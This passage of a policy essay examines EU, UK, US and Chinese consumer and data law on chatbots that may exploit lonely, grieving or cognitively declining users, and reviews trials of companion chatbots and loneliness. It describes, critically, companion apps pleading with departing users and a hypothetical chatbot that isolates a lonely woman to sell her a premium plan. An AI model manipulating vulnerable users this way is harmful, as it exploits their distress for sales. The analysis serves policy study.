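If such a mild phrase can be illegal, it could also be illegal to tell departing users that leaving would hurt their companion, as some companion apps did. This may be true even though the users weren't buying anything when they said goodbye. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, the kind that consumer law protects. An app that pressed a user to stay would therefore be influencing a protected decision.

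The Commission could add new dark patterns to the blacklist without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues would also let it update the rest of the blacklist, including the entries on offline selling. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog is more cautious, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the Parliament and the Council, and opponents will surely argue that a ban is one of those elements.

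### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 of the proposal concerns products that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would have to let adults switch off features that encourage people to continue, such as autoplay, rewards for daily use and "simulated relationships". A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, contains stricter rules for children.

This is the part of the proposal that most directly concerns companion chatbots, and critics find it weak. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called the decision a "historic mistake", as reported in The Brussels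 Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objected that an off switch requires users to make a choice that the apps are built to undermine.

Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for the Digital Fairness Act, promised that it would "put consumers back in control", according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*.

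For endless scrolling, the critics seem to be right that defaults matter, because few people look through settings. Companion chatbots are a harder case. The simulated relationship is the whole product, so if it were off by default, every user would switch it on. An off switch doesn't help much either, since the lonely 35-year-old would have to switch off a companion that keeps telling her it needs her. Banning the pleading, which Article 10 might do, would be more useful and would let her keep the companion. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the Commission to make clear that an off switch is no defence to manipulation, and for companion apps this seems more important than the default.

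### Profiled advertising and the missing ban

The Commission had a wider aim before it drafted the act. Its 2025 consultation included personalised targeting that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Another firm's account of the consultation, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, mentions traders who detect grief or financial stress and tailor their selling to it. These descriptions fit the widower and the man with payday loans almost exactly.

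Article 12 of the proposal is much narrower. It would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the targeting uses special-category data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. The Digital Services Act already has similar rules for online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits behind the proposal, also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not include that ban. The claim about the impact assessment rests on the blog alone, but other sources confirm that Article 12 is narrow. *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the same two situations, as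 does the Commission's statement reported in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*. TechCentral.ie describes restrictions on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but this appears to be a loose summary.

The gap matters because special categories of data include depression, which concerns health, but not bereavement or debt. A shop would break Article 12 if it profiled customers as depressed and advertised to them on that basis, but not if it profiled them as recently widowed. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that special-category data include data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a profile of loneliness might qualify if it also revealed an illness. Otherwise the authority would have to use the general test and prove in each case that the advertising distorted people's decisions.

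Business groups had argued against rules of this kind. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, warned that protecting categories of vulnerable people would overlap with data protection law and the Digital Services Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which several associations signed, objected more generally to adding regulation where EU law already applies. The overlap is real for age and health, but it is much smaller for grief and debt, which the missing ban would have added, because the existing advertising bans cover neither.

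*Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed chance"), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, criticises the proposal for leaving the trade in advertising data alone. The site's reporters had found that the industry sorts people into categories such as "Moms who shop like crazy" and gambling addiction. Advertisers who buy such a category rely on inferences somebody else has already made.

Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Unlike in Article 12, vulnerability here includes grave personal circumstances. A law firm's summary, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), takes this to mean that companies may not show such people higher prices. A travel site that knew a man was flying to his wife's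 funeral, for example, could not charge him more for that reason. The rule would not help the widower who paid 40 dollars a month, because everybody else paid the same price. Neither article would oblige traders to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which affects how much companies gain by not knowing.

### What the Commission expects to gain

According to TechCentral.ie, the Commission estimates that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics, and that these cost consumers about 10.3 billion euros a year. It expects the reforms to save up to 13.7 billion euros (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the savings figure includes the value of people's time. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what people would have bought otherwise, which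 is hard to establish even for one customer.

Enforcement may matter as much as the new rules. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that much deceptive design was arguably already illegal but spread anyway, because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments. Under the proposals, the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It could do so only if the rules applied directly, without national laws in between. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the more important reason for replacing a directive with a regulation.

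### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the 2005 rules when it left the EU, then replaced them with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The new rules still use an average consumer and a separate test for vulnerable groups, but they include people's circumstances as a source of vulnerability. The Act doesn't use the EU proposal's phrase about a misfortune grave enough to impair judgement. Bereavement and debt easily count as circumstances, and loneliness at least arguably does. The seller must still have been able to foresee that the group would be particularly vulnerable to the practice. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

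The main federal consumer law in the United States bans unfair or deceptive practices without listing vulnerable groups. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, explained in a 1983 policy statement that it normally judges deception by how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim. When a seller targets a particular audience, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that audience instead. For example, it would judge an advertisement for a cancer cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on them, even if the claim might not deceive a healthy reader.

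To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In a 1980 statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. By that standard, taking $480 a year from each of 100,000 forgetful customers could easily qualify, whereas the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act require significant harm to each person. The FTC's test can also account for vulnerability when it considers whether consumers could have avoided the injury, since someone who can't remember subscribing can't reasonably be expected to cancel.

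The FTC has used its powers against subscription designs without having to show that anyone was vulnerable. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. That same month, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

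The laws differ most in who counts as vulnerable and in what the seller must have known:

| Rule | Who is protected | What the seller must have known or done |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive of 2005, group test | People vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity | Could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability |
| EU Directive of 2005, misfortune factor | Anyone in a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Was aware of it |
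| Proposed EU act, group test | People vulnerable through disability, age, credulity or a grave misfortune or circumstance | Could reasonably have foreseen it |
| Proposed EU act, personalised pricing | Minors and vulnerable people | Knew with reasonable certainty |
| UK Act of 2024 | People vulnerable through age, health, credulity or circumstances, among others | Could reasonably have foreseen it |
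| US deception policy | A reasonable member of the targeted audience | Targeted that audience |

### Facebook and the moods of teenagers

There is no leading case yet under any of these laws about a chatbot that exploited grief or loneliness. Older disputes about data give a better idea of what a claimant would have to prove.

In May 2017, *The Australian* revealed the leaked Facebook document that Susser and colleagues discuss. According to the newspaper, two of the company's Australian executives had written the 23-page document for a bank. It described how Facebook could analyse posts and photos to tell when young people felt "defeated", "anxious" or "a failure", and covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand.

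Facebook first apologised and promised to investigate, then called the article misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous and had never been used to target advertisements. In April 2025, the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information about teenagers with advertisers. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was false.

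The document is evidence that Facebook could recognise signs of distress and thought this might interest an advertiser, but it did not lead to a court ruling on whether anyone had targeted teenagers in this way. A regulator would also have needed records showing that an advertiser timed ads to teenagers' moods, and under the 2005 Directive would have had to show that this was likely to change what they bought. Only Facebook had those records, which is a good argument for Helberger and colleagues' proposal to shift the burden of proof.

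### Epsilon's lists

Epsilon, an American marketing company, sold lists of consumers to businesses that sent advertising by post. From 2008 to 2017, some of its clients were fraudsters who wrote to people about fake prizes and personal predictions from psychics. Many victims were old. Epsilon predicted who would respond to the next letter from data about what people had responded to before, and sold the fraudsters data on more than 30 million consumers.

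In January 2021, Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to commit mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors would drop the charge if the company kept to the terms.

The letters were fraudulent, so the prosecutors did not need a legal definition of vulnerability. The main issue was whether people at Epsilon knew what their clients were doing. According to the Justice Department, employees kept selling data to such clients after authorities had arrested or charged others for similar schemes.

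Epsilon's models also worked without data on who was old or confused. They used past responses to predict future ones, and people who had fallen for one letter were likely to fall for another. An assistant trained on sales could find forgetful customers in the same way. But the criminal charge depended on knowledge and fraud, and the shop's plan is a genuine product. If nobody at the shop knew what the assistant had learned, a prosecutor would have a weak case. A consumer authority would have a stronger one because it need not prove intent.

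### The gambler who clicked "accept"

In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2025), a man recovering from a gambling addiction sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming. They had used cookies to collect data about him, profiled him and sent him personalised marketing. The companies argued that he had agreed to the cookies and the marketing, and he had clicked the relevant buttons.

The High Court in London found that his consent was not valid. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that compulsive gambling had impaired his ability to make free choices about marketing that fed the compulsion. Without valid consent, the companies had no lawful basis for the cookies and the direct marketing, or for the profiling that connected the two.

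He had to prove that his addiction had affected these particular decisions, and he had his own testimony and a long record of his gambling, which is more evidence than most people who regret a purchase could produce. Because his claim was under data protection law rather than consumer law, he did not have to show what the average consumer would have done. He also did not have to prove that the companies had set out to target addicts.

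The companies objected that a business can't know the state of mind of every customer who clicks a button. The objection is serious because the ruling makes a business responsible for a defect in consent that it may be unable to see. The ruling is a High Court decision, so it doesn't bind higher courts, and anyone relying on it should check how those courts have since treated it. If its reasoning holds, a shop that profiles the widower on the basis that he clicked "accept" in the week after his wife's funeral takes the risk that he was in no state to agree.

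## Should a chatbot try to detect vulnerability at all?

The companies that lost *RTM v Bonne Terre* could have avoided the case by never profiling the gambler. They could also have studied his data more closely, noticed the addiction and stopped sending him offers. A shop with a chatbot has the same choice. Its assistant can deliberately protect the widower only if it notices that he is grieving or forgetful, but it can then use the same inference to pressure him to buy. If the shop forbids such inferences, the assistant can't deliberately protect him or exploit his vulnerability.

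A chatbot barred from inferring vulnerability may still pressure a grieving user by accident, since training on sales can teach it to respond to grief without explicitly identifying it. A ban on inference would therefore stop all deliberate protection but only some exploitation. It is also unclear how a developer could comply fully, since Chen and colleagues could read estimates of a user's age and education from a chatbot's internal activity. A company has more control over whether it extracts, stores and acts on such estimates than over whether the chatbot forms them.

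### Reasons to look

The case for detection is strongest when someone's life is in danger, because a chatbot can't sensibly treat every user as suicidal. If it showed a helpline number in every conversation, people would soon ignore the number. The case is also strong for children, because many conversations that are harmless for adults are unsuitable for a twelve-year-old. A service that can't tell adults from children has to restrict everyone or no one.

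Checking that a buyer understands an offer requires much less. If the assistant asks the widower what he would be paying and he says 40 dollars a year, his answer shows that he has misunderstood. The assistant doesn't need to determine whether the cause is grief, dementia or a badly written page.

Companies may also need some information about vulnerability to check their own conduct. A bank that doesn't know which customers are ill or bereaved can't easily tell whether those customers pay more than others for the same account.

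### Reasons not to

A company that wants to find the few users in crisis has to scan everyone's messages. People who know this may say less, including those who most need to talk. A teenager who expects the chatbot to alert her parents might stop mentioning self-harm to it.

When a condition is rare, most of the people a detector flags may not have it, as the earlier calculation showed. A wrong label can stay on someone's record and affect how they are treated later. "Possible cognitive decline" in a customer profile might lead staff to talk down to a man who had only asked the same question twice, and he would probably never learn why.

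The label may also reach people the company never intended to see it. BetterHelp, an American online therapy service, promised to keep its users' health information private. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the service then shared their email addresses and intake questionnaire answers with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

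A court can prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete sensitive inferences about its users. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order lapsed that autumn.

### When a guess becomes health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing special-category data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Processing covers almost anything a company does with data, such as collecting, analysing or storing it. Three Court of Justice judgments suggest that a chatbot's guess about someone's health can count as health data.

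The first, a 2022 ruling, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published these declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that such a name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, and that publishing it therefore counted as processing special-category data.

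In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court considered data that Facebook's owner collected about people's visits to other websites, some of which dealt with sensitive subjects. It held that such data can be special-category data even if what they reveal is incorrect and the company wasn't trying to find it out. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

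*Lindenapotheke* (2024) was about a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the customers' orders were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. It required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer.

None of these cases involved a chatbot. But if the shop's system records that the widower's memory is probably failing, that record is very likely health data, even if his memory is fine. So people whom a detector flags wrongly have the same protection as those it flags correctly. It is less clear whether this holds when the evidence is weak, because the Court has not set a minimum. A repeated question is poor evidence of dementia, whereas an order for medicine is decent evidence that somebody is unwell.

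His age, bereavement, debts and loneliness mostly fall outside the GDPR's special categories of data, so the GDPR is strictest about detecting illness and cognitive decline. That strictness is a sensible protection against misuse, but it also makes people with those conditions the hardest for a company to help.

### What could a provider rely on?

A provider needs a legal basis to process any personal data. To guess a user's age or grief, it might rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to show that the processing is necessary and that the user's interests do not outweigh its own. Noting that a user is bereaved could pass this test if the purpose is to avoid upsetting him, but probably not if the purpose is to sell him company in the evenings.

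Health data also require one of the GDPR's special exceptions. Explicit consent is the most obvious, but a condition that makes someone vulnerable may also impair his consent, as in the gambler's case. A provider could partly avoid this problem by asking early. A man in good health might agree to let his assistant warn him if he starts ordering the same things repeatedly, although he must remain free to change his mind.

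The GDPR also has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, which roughly means their life. For health data, it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it fits an unconscious patient much better than a suicidal user who can still send messages. A provider also cannot claim that users made their health information public by sharing it in a private chat.

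National law can fill some of these gaps. Britain, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, lets organisations process health data to protect the finances of adults whose illness, injury or disability makes them less able to do so themselves. The provision applies when the organisation can't reasonably get consent, or when asking for it would defeat the purpose. A bank could rely on this if it suspected that a customer with dementia was paying a fraudster.

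A legal basis for using data for safety does not automatically cover using it for sales, because the GDPR restricts using data for purposes incompatible with the original one. In *Schrems* (2024), the Court of Justice also held that a social network must limit, by time and type, the personal data it uses for advertising. On online platforms, the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on special-category data applies whatever legal basis a company claims, as CIPL points out, so even explicit consent would not lift it.

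### When it pays not to know

Some rules apply only to companies that already know about a vulnerability. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban profiled advertising to minors and harmful personalised prices, but both bans require "reasonable certainty" and neither obliges a trader to process more data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says this makes both bans narrower than the headlines suggest, and techUK reads them as concerned with data that traders already process.

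This limit protects privacy. Without it, a travel site might ask every customer for identification and a reason for the trip, in case one of them was a child or was flying to a funeral. Most people would reasonably object to proving their age and explaining their trip before they could buy a ticket.

But a company can profit from a guess long before it is certain. Suppose the travel site considers adding 50 dollars to a fare. A bereaved customer pays it because he has to travel. Among other customers, some pay and some go elsewhere, so the surcharge loses the site an average of 10 dollars each. If *p* is the chance that a customer is bereaved, the surcharge is profitable when

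50*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above one in six. Nobody would call a one-in-six chance reasonable certainty. The site could therefore charge many bereaved people more without ever knowing, in the legal sense, that any particular one of them was bereaved.

The rule could also reward a company for not examining its evidence. A shop might discard chat messages before anyone analysed them, or set prices with a model trained on sales and never check what those prices depended on. A court might refuse to accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but it would first have to decide whether a company knows what is in messages nobody has read.

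The proposal's general test for vulnerable groups is a partial remedy because it depends on what a trader could foresee. The European Commission's text also drops the current requirement that the group be "clearly identifiable", so the test could cover an online shop's bereaved customers even if they have nothing else in common. National courts and authorities could order a company to disclose evidence about how a practice works and how it affects consumers. However, an authority using the general test would have to show that the practice was likely to distort people's decisions. For personalised prices, it would have to show only likely harm, a term the proposal does not define.

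Regulators could make companies run the removal test on invented customers. This would give companies less reason to stay ignorant of customers' vulnerabilities, without requiring more surveillance. A travel site, for example, could compare fares for pairs of searches that differ only in whether they include signs of a funeral. No real customer would have to reveal a bereavement, but the test would miss any cue that nobody thought to include.

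### California waits for the user to say something

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not normally apply to the widower's assistant.

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation, prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

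Other duties begin when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must then tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The reports include the number of crisis referrals the operator made, without identifying anyone. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

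The word "expresses" seems to limit the duty to what users say, but somebody still has to recognise when a user has expressed a suicidal thought. A user who writes "I want to kill myself" clearly has, and one who writes that he has found a new home for his dog and won't need the flat after Friday may have too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that, to comply, operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental-health information, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. The law also requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

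The Forum adds that what counts as knowing a user is a minor may depend on how much information the operator collects and on another Californian law, AB 1043. As passed in 2025, that law has the person who sets up a phone or computer enter the user's age. From 2027, apps can receive an age bracket from the device, and a developer who receives one counts as knowing the user's age bracket. This is a good answer to deliberate ignorance, because the developer learns that a user is, say, under 13 without reading her messages or seeing her date of birth. It fails if a parent enters the wrong age or the child borrows an adult's phone.

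### China requires companies to watch

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that platforms must detect emotional distress and intervene in crises. The main duties, as described in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), are these:

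| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The user shows extreme emotions | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| The user's life is in danger, or the user faces a major loss of property | Intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| The user shows signs of excessive dependence | Show reminders that the content comes from an AI, and of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use |
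| The user is a minor | Move the user to a restricted mode, with no virtual partners or family members |

Providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, show them safety warnings and respond promptly to their requests for help. Providers may not emotionally manipulate any user into unreasonable decisions that harm the user's interests.

These rules cover much more than suicide. They could apply to a retired man whose virtual girlfriend is persuading him to transfer his savings, because he faces a major loss of property. But the duty to contact somebody works only if that contact is safe. If the man were instead losing his savings to the nephew he named as his contact when he registered, the provider would alert the nephew.

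Under an earlier draft of the rules, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), providers were to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected", but had to work out for themselves how to do both. The final rules are somewhat more specific about data. Providers must encrypt or otherwise secure conversations, let users delete them, and generally get explicit consent before sharing them with third parties. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. These data rules don't clearly stop a provider from using what it observes of a user's distress to sell that user things, although the ban on emotional manipulation might.

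In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it", 2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the rules use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable and should also consider people's mental condition. This would cover a depressed 35-year-old, whom the special protections for the young and old miss, but it would require providers to judge the mental health of all their users.

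The rules exclude customer service, so they probably don't cover the widower's assistant, unless its offer of company at any hour counts as continuing emotional interaction. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at 200,000 yuan, or about 30,000 dollars, even when a violation damages someone's health. A large company would worry far more about an order to stop providing the service.

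Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence", 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. It concludes that the American laws intervene only in extreme cases and otherwise let users decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within the relationship, so it can respond to dependence before anybody is suicidal, but it requires companies to judge how attached their users should be.

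### Britain's banks have to be ready

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and lenders, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. Its 2021 guidance groups the causes under health, life events, resilience and capability. Bereavement counts as a life event, and having little money to fall back on counts as low resilience, so the widower and the man with payday loans would both qualify.

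Firms have a duty to work out what vulnerabilities their customers are likely to have, and to design products, messages and customer service with those in mind, even before any customer discloses a need or shows signs of one. When a customer does, firms have a further duty. Staff should recognise the signs and ask about the customer's needs where relevant, though they do not have to diagnose anyone. They should then respond, for example by explaining a loan again or allowing more time to decide.

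The FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023, also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must test whether customers can understand important messages, and monitor whether customers with signs of vulnerability do worse than others. A lender that replaced its staff with a chatbot would have the same obligations.

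Under this approach, a lender gains little by not checking for vulnerability, because it has to answer for results. If customers in debt keep taking its most expensive loan, it can't excuse itself by saying that it never asked about their debts. But "good outcomes" is a vague standard, and a cautious lender might meet it by turning vulnerable people away. The approach also depends on a specialised regulator that already supervises the firms and can demand their records, and most online shops have no such regulator.

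### Where the result goes

A company that detects vulnerability could limit the result to safety uses. A separate program would read the conversation and set a flag, which could display a helpline or switch off certain offers. The systems that choose offers, set prices and train the assistant would have no access to the flag, and the company would delete it after a short time.

The main weakness of separation is that a sales system may not need the flag. If the shop still trains its assistant on sales, the assistant reads the same words about the dead wife and can learn to use them. Separation therefore works only if the company also stops rewarding the assistant for sales in conversations where it fears exploitation.

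The flag can also leak through its effects. If flagged customers receive no offers for a month, an analyst in the marketing department can list the regular customers whose offers stopped. The shop could hide the pattern by also pausing offers to some randomly chosen customers, though it would lose some sales.

Organisations also change their minds about such boundaries. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, shared anonymised data from its conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity stopped sharing the data in January 2022, after Politico reported the arrangement. It had disclosed the sharing in its terms, but probably few people read them in the middle of a crisis.

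Another option is to run the detector on the user's own phone. Apple looks for nude images in children's messages this way, so the images do not have to go to Apple for checking. A phone could similarly warn its owner, without telling the shop, that he had already bought something. But most chatbots run on a company's servers, which receive the conversation anyway. A phone can run only a fairly small model, and outsiders will find it harder to measure the mistakes of a detector whose results stay on the phone. Anyone who shares the phone may also see the warnings.

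### Asking users, or protecting everyone

Users could instead tell the chatbot what they need by choosing settings such as "show me the yearly price" or "don't let me buy anything after midnight". These settings describe a need without naming a condition, so they reveal less than a ticked box marked "dementia". British gamblers can already exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites by registering with a scheme called GAMSTOP.

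People have to recognise a problem before they can declare it, which is difficult for someone who is losing his memory or in the middle of a manic episode. Some will be ashamed to declare it. A list of people who don't trust themselves to shop after midnight would also be valuable to a dishonest advertiser, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as any vulnerability it inferred.

Finally, a company can give everyone the same protection. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends making fairness by design and by default part of the EU's legal standard of professional diligence for businesses. For the shop, this could mean that the assistant tells every customer the yearly price and never mentions a customer's family to make a sale.

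Protecting vulnerable customers can take little of other customers' time. Suppose 10,000 customers each spend ten seconds confirming the yearly price, which adds up to about 28 hours. If 100 of them are forgetful and the step prevents 20 unwanted subscriptions, it saves those 20 people a total of 9,600 dollars a year, or about 340 dollars for every hour spent confirming. The tradeoff would be much worse if everyone had to wait a week, or if there were so many confirmations that people stopped reading them.

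The proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect consumers in this way when AI agents make purchases for them. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), each consumer would choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, some or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. Nobody would have to establish who was vulnerable. But the rule excludes financial services, so it would not help the man a chatbot steers towards an expensive payday loan for a referral fee.

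Defaults can't replace detection when someone is about to harm themselves or when a service has to treat children differently, but for ordinary sales they can provide much of the same protection. The woman with dementia who keeps reordering the same food supplement needs a reminder that she already has it. The shop could show every customer who reorders within a week the date of their last order and ask whether they want more. It already has the order history it would need for this, and it wouldn't have to infer anything about her memory.

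## What should a chatbot do when it notices loneliness, grief or cognitive decline?

Showing every customer the yearly price is a sound default, but no default can determine how a chatbot should answer a man who has just mentioned that his wife died. Ignoring what he said would also be a response. Loneliness, grief and a failing memory each leave people open to a different kind of pressure, so each calls for a different reply.

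### Loneliness

Suppose the 35-year-old woman with the companion chatbot writes on a Friday evening that she hasn't spoken to anyone since Tuesday. A supportive chatbot would keep her company for a while and ask how the week went. If she had once mentioned a cousin, it might offer to help her write to him. An exploitative chatbot would tell her that people always let her down, that it never will, and that the premium plan would let them talk all night. That reply sells her something and makes the cousin look like a worse option than he is.

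The chatbot's decision is harder if she answers that she has tried her cousin, finds people tiring, and enjoys the nightly chats more than anything else in her day. Recommending human company every evening would be nagging, and would treat her account of her own life as a symptom. But if the chatbot never raised the subject, it might keep her pleasantly occupied while her last friendships lapsed. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how weeks or months of chatting affect lonely people.

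### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness briefly. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to a companion chatbot, and the ratings fell by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas, one of the experiment's researchers, compares this relief to that of talking to a human stranger. He describes it as acute rather than durable because it did not build up from one session to the next.

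Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' moods, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need the chance to give support. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

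In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day with either the companion app Replika or word puzzles. Among the 155 who finished the three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika users had a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. A trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

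*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week trial of 2,028 British adults, so its results are harder to dismiss because of sample size. Compared with versions of the AI that avoided a relationship with the user, versions that sought one changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04. The margins of error rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations). A rougher comparison with people who had used the AI only once suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

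In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), the first version of the paper, reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, and that people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, so it no longer supports the claim that a voice relieves loneliness.

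In both versions of the paper, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. In the first version, the regression coefficient for daily time was 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence. But participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

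In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison by blocking more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. The block lasted two weeks for one group and a single day for the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also met people in person more often. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

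Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. A chatbot might therefore displace human contact by helping with practical tasks such as spreadsheets. However, participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, so some may have expected to feel better. The block had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

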